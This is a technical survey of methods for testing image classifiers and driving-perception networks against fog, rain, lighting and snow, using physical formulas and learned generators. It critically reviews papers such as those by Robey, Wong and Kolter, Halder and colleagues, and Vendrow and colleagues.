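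Tests of driving software still use fog of this kind. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) surveyed the literature and identified 38 types of image change, including fog, which they describe as a reduction in contrast and colour saturation. They set the maximum severity by strengthening each change until they could no longer understand the scene, then stepping back one level, and they divided the range below into five equal steps. This keeps the pictures readable, but the fifth level of fog depends on one group's judgement of what is readable and is not tied to weather reports.

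Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) brought Koschmieder's law into a general benchmark in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*. Most of their 20 corruptions use the geometry of the scene. Fog thickens with distance, and camera motion blurs near objects more than far ones. ImageNet has no depth maps, so they estimated depth from single photographs with the MiDaS network.

To check whether estimated depth is good enough, Kar and colleagues generated 1,280 corrupted images from scenes with known depth, once with the true values and once with the MiDaS estimates. The errors of a network that predicts which way surfaces face had a correlation of 0.79 across the two versions. The scenes came from scans of indoor rooms, so this is only indirect evidence about fog over a street, where distances reach hundreds of metres.

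They matched severity to ImageNet-C by structural similarity, which measures how closely two images match in local brightness, contrast and pattern. At each level, the average similarity between clear and foggy images is the same in both benchmarks. This makes the comparison between the two kinds of fog fair, but it also means that the new benchmark's levels have no fixed visibility either.

On ImageNet, the two benchmarks ranked training methods similarly, with some exceptions. For example, training on adversarially chosen noise did better than AugMix on the original corruptions but about equally well on the geometric ones. These scores average over many corruptions, so they do not show how much depth matters for fog alone.

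### Rain: streaks nearby, a veil in the distance

A camera can record nearby raindrops individually, so a rain generator has to place drops as well as dim the view. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette built such a generator in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019). It takes a photograph, its depth map and a rainfall rate, which measures severity as the depth of water that would cover flat ground in an hour. They describe 10 mm/h as moderate rain and anything over 50 mm/h as heavy. Outside the tropics, rates above 200 mm/h usually last only a few minutes.

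The rate determines how many drops are in the air and how large they are. Halder and colleagues relied on measurements from Ottawa, for which Marshall and Palmer published a formula in 1948. The number of drops per cubic metre of air and per millimetre of diameter D is

N(D) = 8000·exp(−ΛD), with Λ = 4.1·R^(−0.21),

where R is the rate in mm/h and D is in millimetres. Heavier rain lowers Λ, which shifts the mixture towards large drops. At 5 mm/h the formula gives about 150 drops wider than 1 mm in each cubic metre, and at 50 mm/h about 730. The number of drops wider than 3 mm rises nearly fiftyfold. The real mixture varies with place and weather.

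A simulator places every drop of at least 1 mm and computes where the drop starts and ends in the image while the shutter is open. A drop falling at 8 metres per second moves 4 cm during a 5-millisecond exposure, so it appears as a streak, and the car's motion tilts the streak. Calculating how light passes through a wobbling drop would take too long, so the generator picks the closest match from a database of 20 streaks, each with 10 patterns of wobble, and stretches it to fit the drop's path.

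The brightness of a streak depends on its surroundings. A raindrop acts as a wide-angle lens that gathers light from a field of 165 degrees, while an ordinary camera covers 70 to 100, so the generator estimates the light from outside the frame by extrapolating from the photograph. It sets the streak's brightness to 94% of the average light in the drop's field of view, which the drop refracts, plus 6% of the average light from all directions, which it reflects. Finally, it blurs streaks that are out of focus and blends them into the picture.

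Most drops are too small or too distant to draw. For one common driving camera, Halder and colleagues calculated that only 1.24% of drops cover more than a pixel at 50 mm/h. The rest act together like fog, with transmission

t = exp(−0.312·R^0.67·d).

This is the fog law with β = 0.312·R^0.67. The distance d must be in kilometres, because if it were in metres, rain of 50 mm/h would block almost 99% of the light within one metre. The formula gives a visibility of about 700 metres at 50 mm/h and 280 metres at 200 mm/h. Even the heaviest rain tested therefore reduces visibility about as much as the second-thinnest fog in Foggy Cityscapes.

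In rain of 200 mm/h, all six object detectors lost at least 12% of their clear-weather score, and three lost 25 to 30%. Six segmentation networks lost almost 60% or more. One of them, ESPNet, was among the best three in clear weather but lost 85% and finished last. Halder and colleagues suggest that the rain streaks create conspicuous patterns that confuse segmentation. These figures are for extreme storms. Even 100 mm/h, which the paper's introduction calls a typical autumn shower, is twice the paper's own threshold for heavy rain.

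In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020), Tremblay, Halder and colleagues extended this work and added a GAN that learned to turn clear photographs into rainy ones. The GAN gives no control over the amount of rain, so they also built a hybrid in which the GAN first changes the scene and the physical generator then adds streaks for a chosen rainfall rate. Physical rain alone roughly tripled the error of depth-estimation networks at 200 mm/h. Hybrid rain raised the error by a further 80 to 100% in the one network they tested it on.

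Both groups asked people to rate how realistic the rain looked. In the first study, 35 participants rated real photographs at 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, the physical rain at 0.57 and the best of three earlier methods at 0.41. In the second study, 67 people rated real photographs at 0.77, the GAN at 0.68, the hybrid at 0.52 and the physical rain at 0.44. Answers to a follow-up question about what made the rain convincing help explain the order. Participants mostly named falling rain and wetness for real photographs. The GAN images conveyed wetness but not falling rain, and the physical images did the opposite.

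Wetness may matter for networks too. Tremblay and colleagues tested a detector on real rainy photographs from nuScenes, another driving collection, and its score was about half of its clear-weather score (a loss of just under 50% by the values in the paper's text, and 55% by those in its table). The rainy photographs show dark, overcast scenes and blurred drops on the lens, which the physical generator does not draw, but no visible falling rain. The clear and rainy photographs also show different streets, so part of the loss may not be due to weather.

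In the first study, training on the generated rain still raised a segmentation network's score on real rainy photographs from 18.7% to 25.6%, though its score on clear ones fell from 40.8% to 39.0%. Each figure comes from only 25 images, because the researchers had to annotate them by hand.

### Nine numbers for the light on a matte surface

Daylight on a building can come from any mixture of sun, sky and reflections, so a full description of the lighting would need a brightness for every direction. A matte surface simplifies this greatly. Plaster and chalk scatter light equally in all directions, so their brightness depends only on how much light they receive. Let n be the direction in which the surface faces and L(ω) the light arriving from direction ω. The surface receives

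E(n) = ∫ L(ω)·max(0, n·ω) dω.

The product n·ω is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Light that strikes the surface head-on gets full weight, light at 60 degrees gets half weight, and light from behind gets zero weight. The pixel's brightness is proportional to ρ·E(n), where ρ is the fraction of light that the surface reflects.

Each point on the surface adds up light from half of all directions, which blurs the fine detail of the lighting. Replacing one broad lamp with a hundred small ones spread over the same area would barely change how a plaster bust looks.

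Spherical harmonics make this precise. They are wave patterns on a sphere, and any lighting is a weighted sum of them, much as any image is a sum of flat wave patterns. Degree 0 has one pattern, which is uniform light. Degree 1 has three, which are gradients from left to right, from top to bottom and from front to back. Degree 2 has five finer patterns, and degree l in general has 2l + 1. The integral for E(n) multiplies every pattern of the same degree by the same factor:

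| Degree | Number of patterns | Factor | Relative to degree 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | π | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2π/3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 5 | π/4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | −π/24 | −0.04 |

Degree 3 disappears and degree 4 nearly does, which leaves the 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 patterns of degrees 0, 1 and 2 as the ones that matter. Ronen Basri and David Jacobs, and independently Ravi Ramamoorthi and Pat Hanrahan, published this result in 2001. These three degrees make up 99.2% of the cosine weighting in the integral, measured by the sum of squares. Liu and colleagues cite Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan for an error of about 1% in pixel brightness.

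If Bₖ is the scene lit by pattern k alone, its image under any distant lighting is approximately

G(x, δ) = δ₁B₁ + δ₂B₂ + … + δ₉B₉.

The nuisance parameter δ consists of nine numbers, or 27 if the light can have any colour. Computing the images Bₖ requires n and ρ at every pixel, so relighting a photograph requires the shape of the scene, just as adding fog requires its depth. The nuisance space also needs a constraint, because some values of δ give negative light in some directions.

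Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of recovering shape by starting from three-dimensional models. Their renderer assumes matte surfaces, distant light sources and light that bounces only once on its way to the camera. Under these assumptions they could write down exactly how each pixel changes with each lighting coefficient. If U is the list of coefficients, I the image and C a cost that falls as the classifier gets closer to failing, the chain rule gives

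∂C/∂U = (∂C/∂I)·(∂I/∂U).

The classifier supplies the first factor and the renderer the second. The attack repeatedly moves U a small step in the direction that lowers C. A pixel attack uses only the first factor and can change each pixel independently, but here changing one coefficient alters the shading of the whole object.

In the T-shirt example, the classifier originally gave "T-shirt" a probability of 86%. Under the new lighting this fell to 21%, behind "miniskirt" at 28%. In another example, "water tower" came first with 48%, ahead of "street sign" with 18%. Liu and colleagues also found a single lighting that fooled the classifier from several viewing angles. Finding such an image took a few seconds, compared with 12 minutes on average for an earlier method that used a neural network as its renderer. The examples show that harmful lighting exists for some objects, but not how often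 a classifier would encounter it outdoors.

The 1% error holds only for matte surfaces that nothing shades, so nine coefficients are less accurate for much everyday lighting. E(n) has no term for the sharp-edged shadow that a tree casts on the road. Glossy surfaces such as car paint reflect fine detail in the lighting that matte surfaces blur. Night-time tests need a different generator because headlamps and street lamps violate the assumption of distant light. A pedestrian 5 metres from a headlamp receives about sixteen times as much light as one 20 metres away.

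Kar and colleagues simulate some lighting changes with Blender, a general graphics program. They place a lamp at the camera to imitate a flash, or elsewhere in the scene to cast shadows. This requires a complete three-dimensional model of the scene, which a single ImageNet photograph doesn't provide. Another approach is to learn a set of lighting changes from photographs of the same rooms under different lamps.

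### How much of the weather has a formula

Given a depth map, Koschmieder's law produces fog from two settings, β and A, so the claim by Robey and colleagues that changes of weather have no analytic model is too strong for fog. Their claim is easier to defend when the only input is a single photograph, because the depth then usually comes from a trained network, and a sunny scene would also need new lighting.

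In *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues consider access to the true physical process unrealistic, so they use approximate substitutes, which can be formulas or learned generators. They use an exact formula to rotate and scale an image, and a GAN to change an object's shape or material.

Halder and colleagues' rain generator uses formulas for the number of drops, their paths and the veil of rain in the distance, but takes the appearance of each streak from a database. They acknowledge that it makes an artificially sharp distinction between drops that form streaks and drops that form the veil. They could have rendered every drop as a streak, but the computation would have taken too long.

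Wet roads are harder to simulate, even though the physics of reflection is well understood. Water darkens asphalt and makes it reflective, so a correct image must show reflections of lamps and buildings, including some that are outside the frame. According to Halder and colleagues, modelling wet surfaces and splashes would require knowing the position and material of every surface in the scene. The hybrid generator leaves wetness to the GAN, which in one image added the reflection of a pole that did not exist. The rainfall rate controls only what the physical generator adds, so the road looks equally wet at 5 and 200 mm/h.

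Settled snow is even harder to describe with a formula. It covers kerbs and lane markings, rounds off edges and hides the colour of whatever is beneath it. The amount on a roof depends on the wind and temperature in the hours before the photograph, so a single number for the amount of snow leaves most of the image unspecified.

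## Generators learned from paired and unpaired images

Settled snow has no practical formula, but a network can learn what a snowy street looks like from the many photographs available. Paired training images show the same scene before and after the change. Unpaired images form two separate collections, such as clear streets and snowy streets, which need not have any scene in common. They are much easier to collect because no scene has to be photographed in both conditions. Robey and colleagues trained their generators on unpaired images, while Wong and Kolter used pairs. Only pairs let a tester compare a generated image with a real photograph of the same scene after the change.

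### Adding snow without pairs

Robey and colleagues treat the generator as a way of turning one distribution of images into another. Take a random clear image x from collection A, draw a random nuisance parameter δ, and compute G(x, δ). Over many repetitions, the generated images should be distributed like the snowy images in collection B. In symbols,

P_B = G # (P_A × P_Δ),

where P_A and P_B are the distributions of clear and snowy images, P_Δ is the distribution of δ, and # stands for the distribution of G's outputs when its inputs come from the distributions in brackets. Training adjusts the generator to bring the two sides as close together as possible. The random δ is necessary because a clear photograph doesn't determine how much snow will fall, so each clear image needs many snowy versions.

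A generator could satisfy this equation by producing a random snowy street each time, whatever x was. The distributions would match, but the road sign in x would be lost, making the generator useless. Robey and colleagues therefore used MUNIT, a translation network that Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*. It splits every image into two codes. The content code c holds what the two collections share, such as the sign and the road, and the style code s holds what is particular to one collection, such as the snow. Each collection has its own encoder and decoder. To add snow, MUNIT encodes a clear image, discards its style code, and passes c to the snowy decoder with a new style code drawn at random, which serves as δ.

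The training loss has four terms:

- Encoding an image and decoding it again within its own collection should return the same image.
- Encoding a translated image should return the content code that went into it.
- Encoding a translated image should also return the style code that went into it. Without this term, the decoder could ignore δ and produce a single snowy version of each scene.
- A discriminator for each collection should be unable to tell translated images from real ones.

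The content term penalises a generator that ignores x, but it doesn't guarantee that the generator preserves labels. Suppose 30 km/h and 80 km/h signs are equally common, and the generator turns each into the other while adding snow. The snowy images still have the right distribution, and the encoder can learn to undo the swap, so all four terms can be as low as before. Copying a sign is probably easier for a network to learn than replacing it, but the loss doesn't require copying. The generator also learns every other difference between the two collections. If most of the snowy photographs were taken in late afternoon, it will learn to add dusk along with the snow.

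δ has two dimensions for images of handwritten digits and house numbers. It has eight for German traffic signs and ImageNet, whether the condition is snow, fog or brightness, and none of the eight is reserved for the amount of snow. Robey and colleagues wanted enough dimensions to capture the variation but few enough to search, and found that these numbers worked.

Robey and colleagues limited the nuisance space to a narrower range of style codes than MUNIT was trained on. MUNIT's training draws each of the code's eight entries from a standard normal distribution, but when training classifiers, they restricted every entry to the range from −1 to 1. A standard normal number falls in that range 68% of the time, so all eight do so only about 5% of the time (0.683⁸ ≈ 0.047). Classifier training therefore excludes about 95% of the codes drawn during MUNIT's training, and if extreme codes produce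 the heaviest snow, it excludes those images too.

### Three ways to train on generated images

With the generator fixed, Robey and colleagues trained classifiers on the original images and on generated versions of them, with equal weight on both. They tried three ways of choosing δ:

- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws δ at random k times, usually ten, and keeps the draw with the highest loss.
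- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) applies the stepwise search of Mądry and colleagues to δ, starting at δ = 0 and taking k steps, again usually ten. This requires a generator through which one can compute gradients.
- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) doesn't search. It adds k randomly generated versions of every image to the training data, usually three.

MRT is a weaker search than "worst of ten" suggests. In the published pseudocode, it draws a separate δ for each image in a batch but compares only the total loss of the whole batch. A set of draws that greatly raises the loss on one image usually doesn't do so on the others, so the totals differ little. If the losses vary independently and follow a normal distribution, choosing the worst of ten draws for each image separately would raise the average loss by 1.54 standard deviations. Choosing one set of draws for a batch of 64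 would raise it by an eighth of that, or 0.19 standard deviations. This may be why MRT and MDA usually score within two or three points of each other.

Gradient search is the standard way to find damaging changes in research on pixel noise, but Robey and colleagues report that random sampling did better against almost all their sources of variation. On house numbers with a shift from low to high brightness, raising the number of gradient steps from one to five lowered MAT's accuracy from 81.9% to 75.6%, while raising the number of random draws from one to twenty improved MRT's from 81.2% to 83.2%. Gradient search may do worse because it pushes δ towards codes for which the generator produces unrealistic images. Their results are more mixed than their summary, however, since MAT came first on three of the seven shifts in one comparison, by 14 points for darker and brighter German traffic signs,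 by 2 for haze and by 0.1 for rain.

### Traffic signs in heavier weather than the generator saw

CURE-TSR is a collection of street-sign images with weather and other conditions at five levels of severity. Robey and colleagues trained each generator on unlabelled images from level 0 (clear) and level 2. They then trained a classifier with MRT on labelled clear images and tested it at levels 3 to 5. The experiment therefore tests whether, for example, a generator trained only on clear and moderately snowy images can help a classifier recognise signs in a blizzard. The two comparison networks had an advantage, since they also trained on labelled images from level 2. The table gives the percentage of signs classified correctly at level 5.

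| Condition | Ordinary training | P-norm training | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Snow | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
| Faded colour | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 |

MRT's lead grows with severity. At level 3, MRT led p-norm training by only 0.1 points on haze and ordinary training by 1.5 points on snow.

Robey and colleagues did not test p-norm training at its best. They used an infinity-norm radius of 8/255, which did much worse than a smaller radius in the CIFAR-10-C tests by Kireev and colleagues. All three classifiers were also very small, with four layers and input images of 32 by 32 pixels. The weather in CURE-TSR is synthetic and was added with visual-effects software, so the generator learned to imitate that software's snow, and the test images contained snow from the same software.

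In their ImageNet experiments, Robey and colleagues trained a generator for each corruption on images from ten classes. They then trained and tested a ResNet-50 on fifty other classes, using MDA for training. They compared MDA with AugMix, which needs no examples of the corruption. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet-C images classified correctly.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | AugMix | MDA |
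|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 8.7 | 29.1 | 24.6 |
| Frost | 16.3 | 29.5 | 36.0 |
| Snow | 20.9 | 1.1 | 31.1 |
| Brightness | 26.9 | 0.6 | 53.0 |
| Contrast | 41.1 | 0.7 | 50.0 |

AugMix's results on the last three rows look like they come from a faulty baseline. Random guessing among fifty classes would give 2%, and a network that had learned anything should do better than that. Wong and Kolter used the same public code for AugMix and also got worse results on CIFAR-10 than its inventors had published, though not nearly this bad. The ordinary network's results are also odd, because it did worse on brightness than on contrast, while brightness was much easier than contrast in the CIFAR-10 tests by Yin and colleagues.

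Fog and frost are therefore the only fair comparisons with AugMix. MDA won on frost, but AugMix won on fog by 4.5 points, even though MDA's generator had learned from foggy images. MDA improved on ordinary training in every row, by 9 to 26 points, so the generators clearly helped, but it is less clear how much they help beyond a good general-purpose method.

A generator can also help on a dataset it did not learn from, but the benefit is smaller. An ordinary network classified 52.0% of snowy CURE-TSR signs correctly. Training with a snow generator learned from CURE-TSR raised this to 74.5%. Training with one learned from ImageNet raised it to 62.2% at best, a little under half the gain.

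Robey and colleagues also combined two generators by feeding the output of one into the other:

G(x, δ) = G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ).

Training this way raised accuracy on images with fog and altered contrast from 8.4% to 23.2%, and on images with fog and higher brightness from 50.3% to 58.8%. As written, the formula gives both generators the same δ, so the fog cannot vary while the brightness stays fixed. A test of how two conditions interact would need a separate δ for each.

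### Learning a set from pairs

Wong and Kolter start from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x. Their generator is the decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

- The encoder sees both x and x̃. It outputs a normal distribution over latent codes, with a mean and a spread for each coordinate.
- The prior network sees only x and also outputs a normal distribution over codes. This is its estimate of which codes are plausible before it knows what the change was.
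- The decoder g(z, x) takes a code z and the original image and tries to rebuild x̃.

Training lowers both the squared difference between x̃ and its reconstruction and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior. The KL divergence measures how much information the code carries about the change beyond what x already implies. Without this term, the encoder could place its codes anywhere, and the decoder would probably not have been trained on codes like those drawn from the prior. Ordinary variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry images, but Wong and Kolter report that theirs does not, because the decoder receives the original image and has to model only the change.

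If μ(x) and σ(x) are the prior's mean and spread, the perturbation set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u, ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε}.

This is the latent ball introduced earlier, shifted and scaled for each image. To choose ε, Wong and Kolter encode a validation set of pairs and take the smallest radius that includes all the encoder's mean codes. They prefer a set that is too large to one that leaves out real changes.

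They then propose two criteria for any learned set. A set has the necessary subset property for a pair if its approximation error is small, meaning that it contains an image within a stated distance of x̃. It has the sufficient likelihood property if images drawn at random from it are likely enough to resemble x̃. The necessary subset property matters for worst-case tests because an attack can find failures only on images in the set. Sufficient likelihood matters for training on random samples. A set containing every possible image would have zero approximation error, so the necessary subset property doesn't rule out sets that are too large.

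### What the two theorems prove

Theorem 1 concerns the necessary subset property. Let E be the decoder's average squared error on codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. A ball around the encoder's mean that contains a fraction 1 − α of those codes must include at least one with an error of at most E/(1 − α). If every code in the ball had a larger error, the overall average would exceed E, because errors are never negative. For a ball that contains half of the codes, the bound is 2E.

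That ball has its centre at the encoder's mean, whereas S(x) has its centre at the prior's mean. A small KL divergence keeps the two distributions close together and similar in spread. If r is the radius of the ball, measured in units of the encoder's spread, the good code lies in S(x) as long as

ε ≥ B·r + √(K₁ + … + K_k).

Here k is the number of latent coordinates, and Kᵢ bounds twice the KL divergence in coordinate i. B is at least 1 and approaches 1 as the divergences shrink.

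Wong and Kolter's figures for CIFAR-10 don't meet this condition. Their latent code has about 500 coordinates, so a ball containing half of the codes has a radius r of about 22. The average KL divergence was 69, so the Kᵢ add up to about 139, and their sum's square root is about 12. Even with B = 1, the theorem needs a radius of about 34, but they used 28. The evidence that their set contains the real corruptions therefore comes from the error they measured on test images, not from the theorem.

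Theorem 2 bounds the average error of images drawn at random from the set by E·H/(1 − α), where H grows exponentially with r and the Kᵢ. With the same figures, the exponent in H is above 500, so the bound is too weak to be informative.

Both bounds become tight as the reconstruction error and the KL divergence go to zero, but usually these two quantities cannot both reach zero. Suppose a photograph has one foggy copy and one snowy copy. If the KL divergence were zero, the encoder would give both copies the same distribution of codes, so the codes would carry no information about which copy to reconstruct. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that these limits may be unattainable, although they attribute this to a general weakness of variational autoencoders. The theorems are best read as an argument that optimizing the training objective moves the generator toward the desired properties.

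The theorems also assume normal distributions with independent coordinates, and they apply to a pair only if its reconstruction error and KL divergence are below the stated thresholds. Training cannot guarantee that both will be below the thresholds for a new photograph, but a tester can check them on held-out pairs.

Neither theorem limits how bad the worst image in the set can be, which is the most important gap for a robustness test. Wong and Kolter give an example in which the error is zero except for a narrow spike of height a and width 2/a². The average error is at most 1/a, so as a grows, the average goes to zero while the maximum goes to infinity. A generator could therefore look excellent on random samples and still have a few codes that produce nonsense, which an attack that searches for high loss is likely to find.

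On the CIFAR-10 test images, the closest image in the set had a mean squared error of about 0.005, a random one 0.029 and the most distant one 0.17. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 means a typical value is off by about 0.07, or 18 levels out of 255, which is more than twice the 8/255 allowed in many pixel attacks. A legitimate set of corruptions also contains images that differ greatly from any particular x̃, so the large maximum error isn't necessarily a flaw.

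### Corruptions and lamps

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter learned one set from 12 of the benchmark's corruptions, including fog, snow and frost, at the highest severity, leaving out the three types of noise. They then trained classifiers in several ways and attacked them by gradient search within the latent ball. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. "New corruptions" are three types that were not used in training, and the last column gives the robust accuracy at a latent radius of 10.2, the largest they report.

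| Training method | Clean | The 12 corruptions | New corruptions | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
| AugMix | 92.0 | 68.8 | 82.9 | 16.8 |
| P-norm (2-norm) | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 20.6 |
| P-norm (infinity-norm) | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 23.6 |
| Corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| Random images from S(x) | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
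| Adversarial images from S(x) | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

The 55.6% figure is more than twice what either form of p-norm training achieved, but the attacks in this test come from the learned set. The same generator also produced the training images, so a network trained on them should do better. Wong and Kolter make the same point and present the comparison only for interest. The radius of 10.2 also covers only three quarters of the real corruptions, and their results at smaller radii (2.7 and 3.9) leave out most fog and snow.

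The two middle columns are better evidence because their images come from the benchmark rather than the generator. Training on random images from the learned set was 2.8 points better on the 12 corruptions than training on the corrupted images, and 4.6 points better on new corruptions. Perhaps the generator adds useful variety by producing images that fall between the corruptions. Training on adversarial images instead of random ones raised the worst-case score by 12 points but made almost no difference in these two columns. On this evidence, the worst case over the learned set measures something that ordinary corruption tests don't.

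In the worst case, p-norm training also did 3 to 6 points better than training on the corrupted images, even though it used no corrupted images. This fits the earlier finding that p-norm training helps more against adversarially chosen weather than against a fixed set of foggy images.

A program generated the CIFAR-10 pairs, so each corruption already had a formula. For lighting, Wong and Kolter used real photographs of a thousand scenes, with each scene photographed under 25 lights. The task was to label the material at every pixel, such as fabric or plastic. A network trained under one fixed light labelled 37.2% of pixels correctly on test photographs with varied lighting, and 14.9% in the worst case over the full learned set.

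Training on all the relit photographs raised these figures to 45.2% and 27.1%. Adversarial training on the learned set gave 41.7% and 35.4%, which is 3.5 points lower on real photographs and 8.3 points higher in the worst case. In this experiment, training directly on the photographs therefore worked better for ordinary lighting when the pairs were available.

The worst-case gain also depends on how much of the set is legitimate. At a radius of 7.35, which covers half of the real lighting changes, adversarial training was only 1.4 points ahead of training on the photographs. Most of its advantage appears at the full radius of 17, where Wong and Kolter note that the generated lighting begins to cast dark shadows that hide the objects. A wrong answer isn't much of a failure when a person can't see whether a dark patch is fabric or plastic.

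### What pairs add

For weather, unpaired images are easier to collect. A car fleet that drives all year photographs both clear and snowy streets without special effort. Pairs require a program, a laboratory or a scene that stays still while someone changes the lamps. But Wong and Kolter's method doesn't need many changed copies of each image. When they trained it to rotate, scale and shift handwritten digits, one changed copy per digit worked about as well as an unlimited supply. A clean original helps more than extra copies do. When they paired corrupted CIFAR-10 images with each other instead of with the clean photograph, the average KL divergence rose from 69 to 183.

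With paired images, a tester can measure the approximation error by holding back some pairs, searching the latent ball for the closest match to each real changed image, and reporting the distance. Unpaired images don't include a true changed version of each original to compare with. Even if the distribution of generated snowy streets matched the real one perfectly, the generator could still be wrong about any particular street.

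Neither method guarantees that a generated image keeps its label, so someone has to look at the images that cause failures before counting them.

### Whether a learned coordinate has a meaning

Measuring accuracy at increasing levels of fog requires a number in the generator that controls only the fog. Neither method provides one. Both learn a space of changes, but the training objective does not determine what each coordinate changes.

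Suppose a perfect generator has two latent numbers, z₁ for the density of the fog and z₂ for how yellow the light is, both independent and standard normal. Now define

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The variables w₁ and w₂ are also independent and standard normal. A second generator that takes w₁ and w₂ produces the same images with the same frequencies, but raising w₁ both thickens the fog and makes the light yellower. Comparing generated images with real ones cannot show which of the two generators training has produced.

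Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if each coordinate controls a single factor, such as fog. They showed that if a distribution has two or more independent coordinates, those coordinates can be completely mixed in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution. A method therefore cannot identify the factors from unlabelled images alone without further assumptions, either built into the method or made about the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and tuning settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

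The theorem doesn't fully apply to the weather generators, because sorting images into clear and snowy is a form of labelling. The sorting provides a training signal for δ to cover whatever differs between the two collections, but it doesn't separate the amount of snow from the size of the flakes or the greyness of the sky. Each of the eight coordinates of δ may affect all three.

This hardly matters for a worst-case test over a ball, because rotating a ball leaves it unchanged and the two generators in the example therefore give the same perturbation set. But the nuisance space that Robey and colleagues use is a cube, and rotating a cube moves its corners. If one of the eight coordinates controls fog density, the cube allows fog up to one standard deviation above the average. If fog density is spread equally over all eight, a corner of the cube allows up to √8, or about 2.8, standard deviations.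 Two generators that fit the data equally well can therefore define tests with very different maximum fog, depending on which rotation training happens to produce.

In principle, encoding paired images of the same street at several known fog densities is a fairly simple way to find which path through the latent space corresponds to thicker fog. Wong and Kolter didn't try this. Their CIFAR-10 set combines 12 corruptions at a single severity, and one latent radius limits all of them together.

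In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) used StyleGAN, a GAN that feeds its latent code into the image layer by layer. As in BigGAN, the early layers mostly control coarse features, and the later ones control colour and fine detail. They treated some layers as relevant to the label and the rest as irrelevant. They kept an image's code for the relevant layers and searched for replacement codes for the others that raised the classifier's loss. On photographs of faces, training on these mixtures reduced a smile detector's error rate by 21%.

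This method doesn't need paired images or a separate collection for each condition, but it divides the code into only two groups. The right division depends on the task, since hair colour is irrelevant to a smile detector but decisive for a hair-colour classifier. Wong and Kolter object that it isn't obvious what such a set will contain. Robey and colleagues note that the method relies on properties specific to StyleGAN and was tested only on colour-based changes to digits and faces.

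### Work since 2020

These early results all come from small classifiers and from generators that newer models have since surpassed. Robey's thesis, dated 2024 and released publicly in 2025, includes the weather generators as one chapter and extends the idea in two others. In one, Robey again uses MUNIT, but to learn how images differ between training collections, such as satellite photographs from different regions or tissue slides from different hospitals, so that a classifier can also work on collections it has never seen. In the other, Robey tries to prove that a classifier is robust to real-world changes instead of testing it with attacks.

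Unpaired translation has moved to diffusion models. *One-Step Image Translation with Text-to-Image Models* (Parmar, Park and colleagues, 2024) takes a diffusion model pretrained on a huge number of captioned images and adapts it to two unpaired collections. Its examples include turning day into night and adding or removing fog, snow and rain. The model had learned what fog looks like before being adapted to either collection, and the adapted model also accepts a text description of the condition.

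## Text-to-image models with adjustable severity

With a text-to-image diffusion model, a tester can specify weather in a text prompt. The simplest test compares a classifier's accuracy on images generated from two prompts, "a picture of a dog" and "a picture of a dog in heavy snow". It needs no depth map or collection of snowy photographs. But the snow is either present or absent, and the second picture often shows a different dog.

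The dog changes because the prompt influences every denoising step. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, and at each of perhaps 100 steps the network uses the prompt to predict the noise still in the image. The early steps mostly settle the layout, such as where the dog stands, and the later ones add texture. Adding "in heavy snow" alters the prediction from the first step, so two runs that start from the same noise diverge before the layout is settled. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) note in *Concept Sliders* that this is why changing the prompt often changes an image's whole structure.

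If the classifier then fails on the snowy picture, the cause may be the snow or the dog's new pose. Averaging over many pictures removes random differences such as pose, but not systematic ones. For example, if huskies appear more often than pugs in captions about snow, the snowy set will contain more huskies.

Adding "light" or "heavy" to the prompt gives at most a few rough levels of severity. For finer control, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that the network receives. They moved gradually from the embedding of a plain prompt towards the embedding of a prompt that mentioned snow. This worked for some classes. For others, the layout still changed, the images became unrealistic, or the condition did not become steadily more severe.

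### Tests built from prompts

A prompt can also change parts of the image that it doesn't mention. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, prompted Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, for "a photo of a plate in the grass". An ImageNet classifier labelled only 2% of the results correctly, but the grass may not be the only cause, because almost all the generated plates were empty and the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them.

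Vendrow and colleagues corrected this with textual inversion, which replaces each class name in the prompt with a new "word", a learned embedding. Training adjusts only this embedding, so that the unchanged diffusion model predicts the noise added to ImageNet photographs of the class as accurately as possible. With the learned word for "plate", moving the plates onto grass lowered accuracy only from 90% to 75%, but emptying them lowered it to 6%. Photographs of real plates, with and without food, confirmed that the missing food was the problem.

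The generated images cover 23 such changes, including weather and lighting. Networks with higher accuracy on unchanged images also tended to do better on new backgrounds, but this tendency was much weaker for new lighting, such as dusk.

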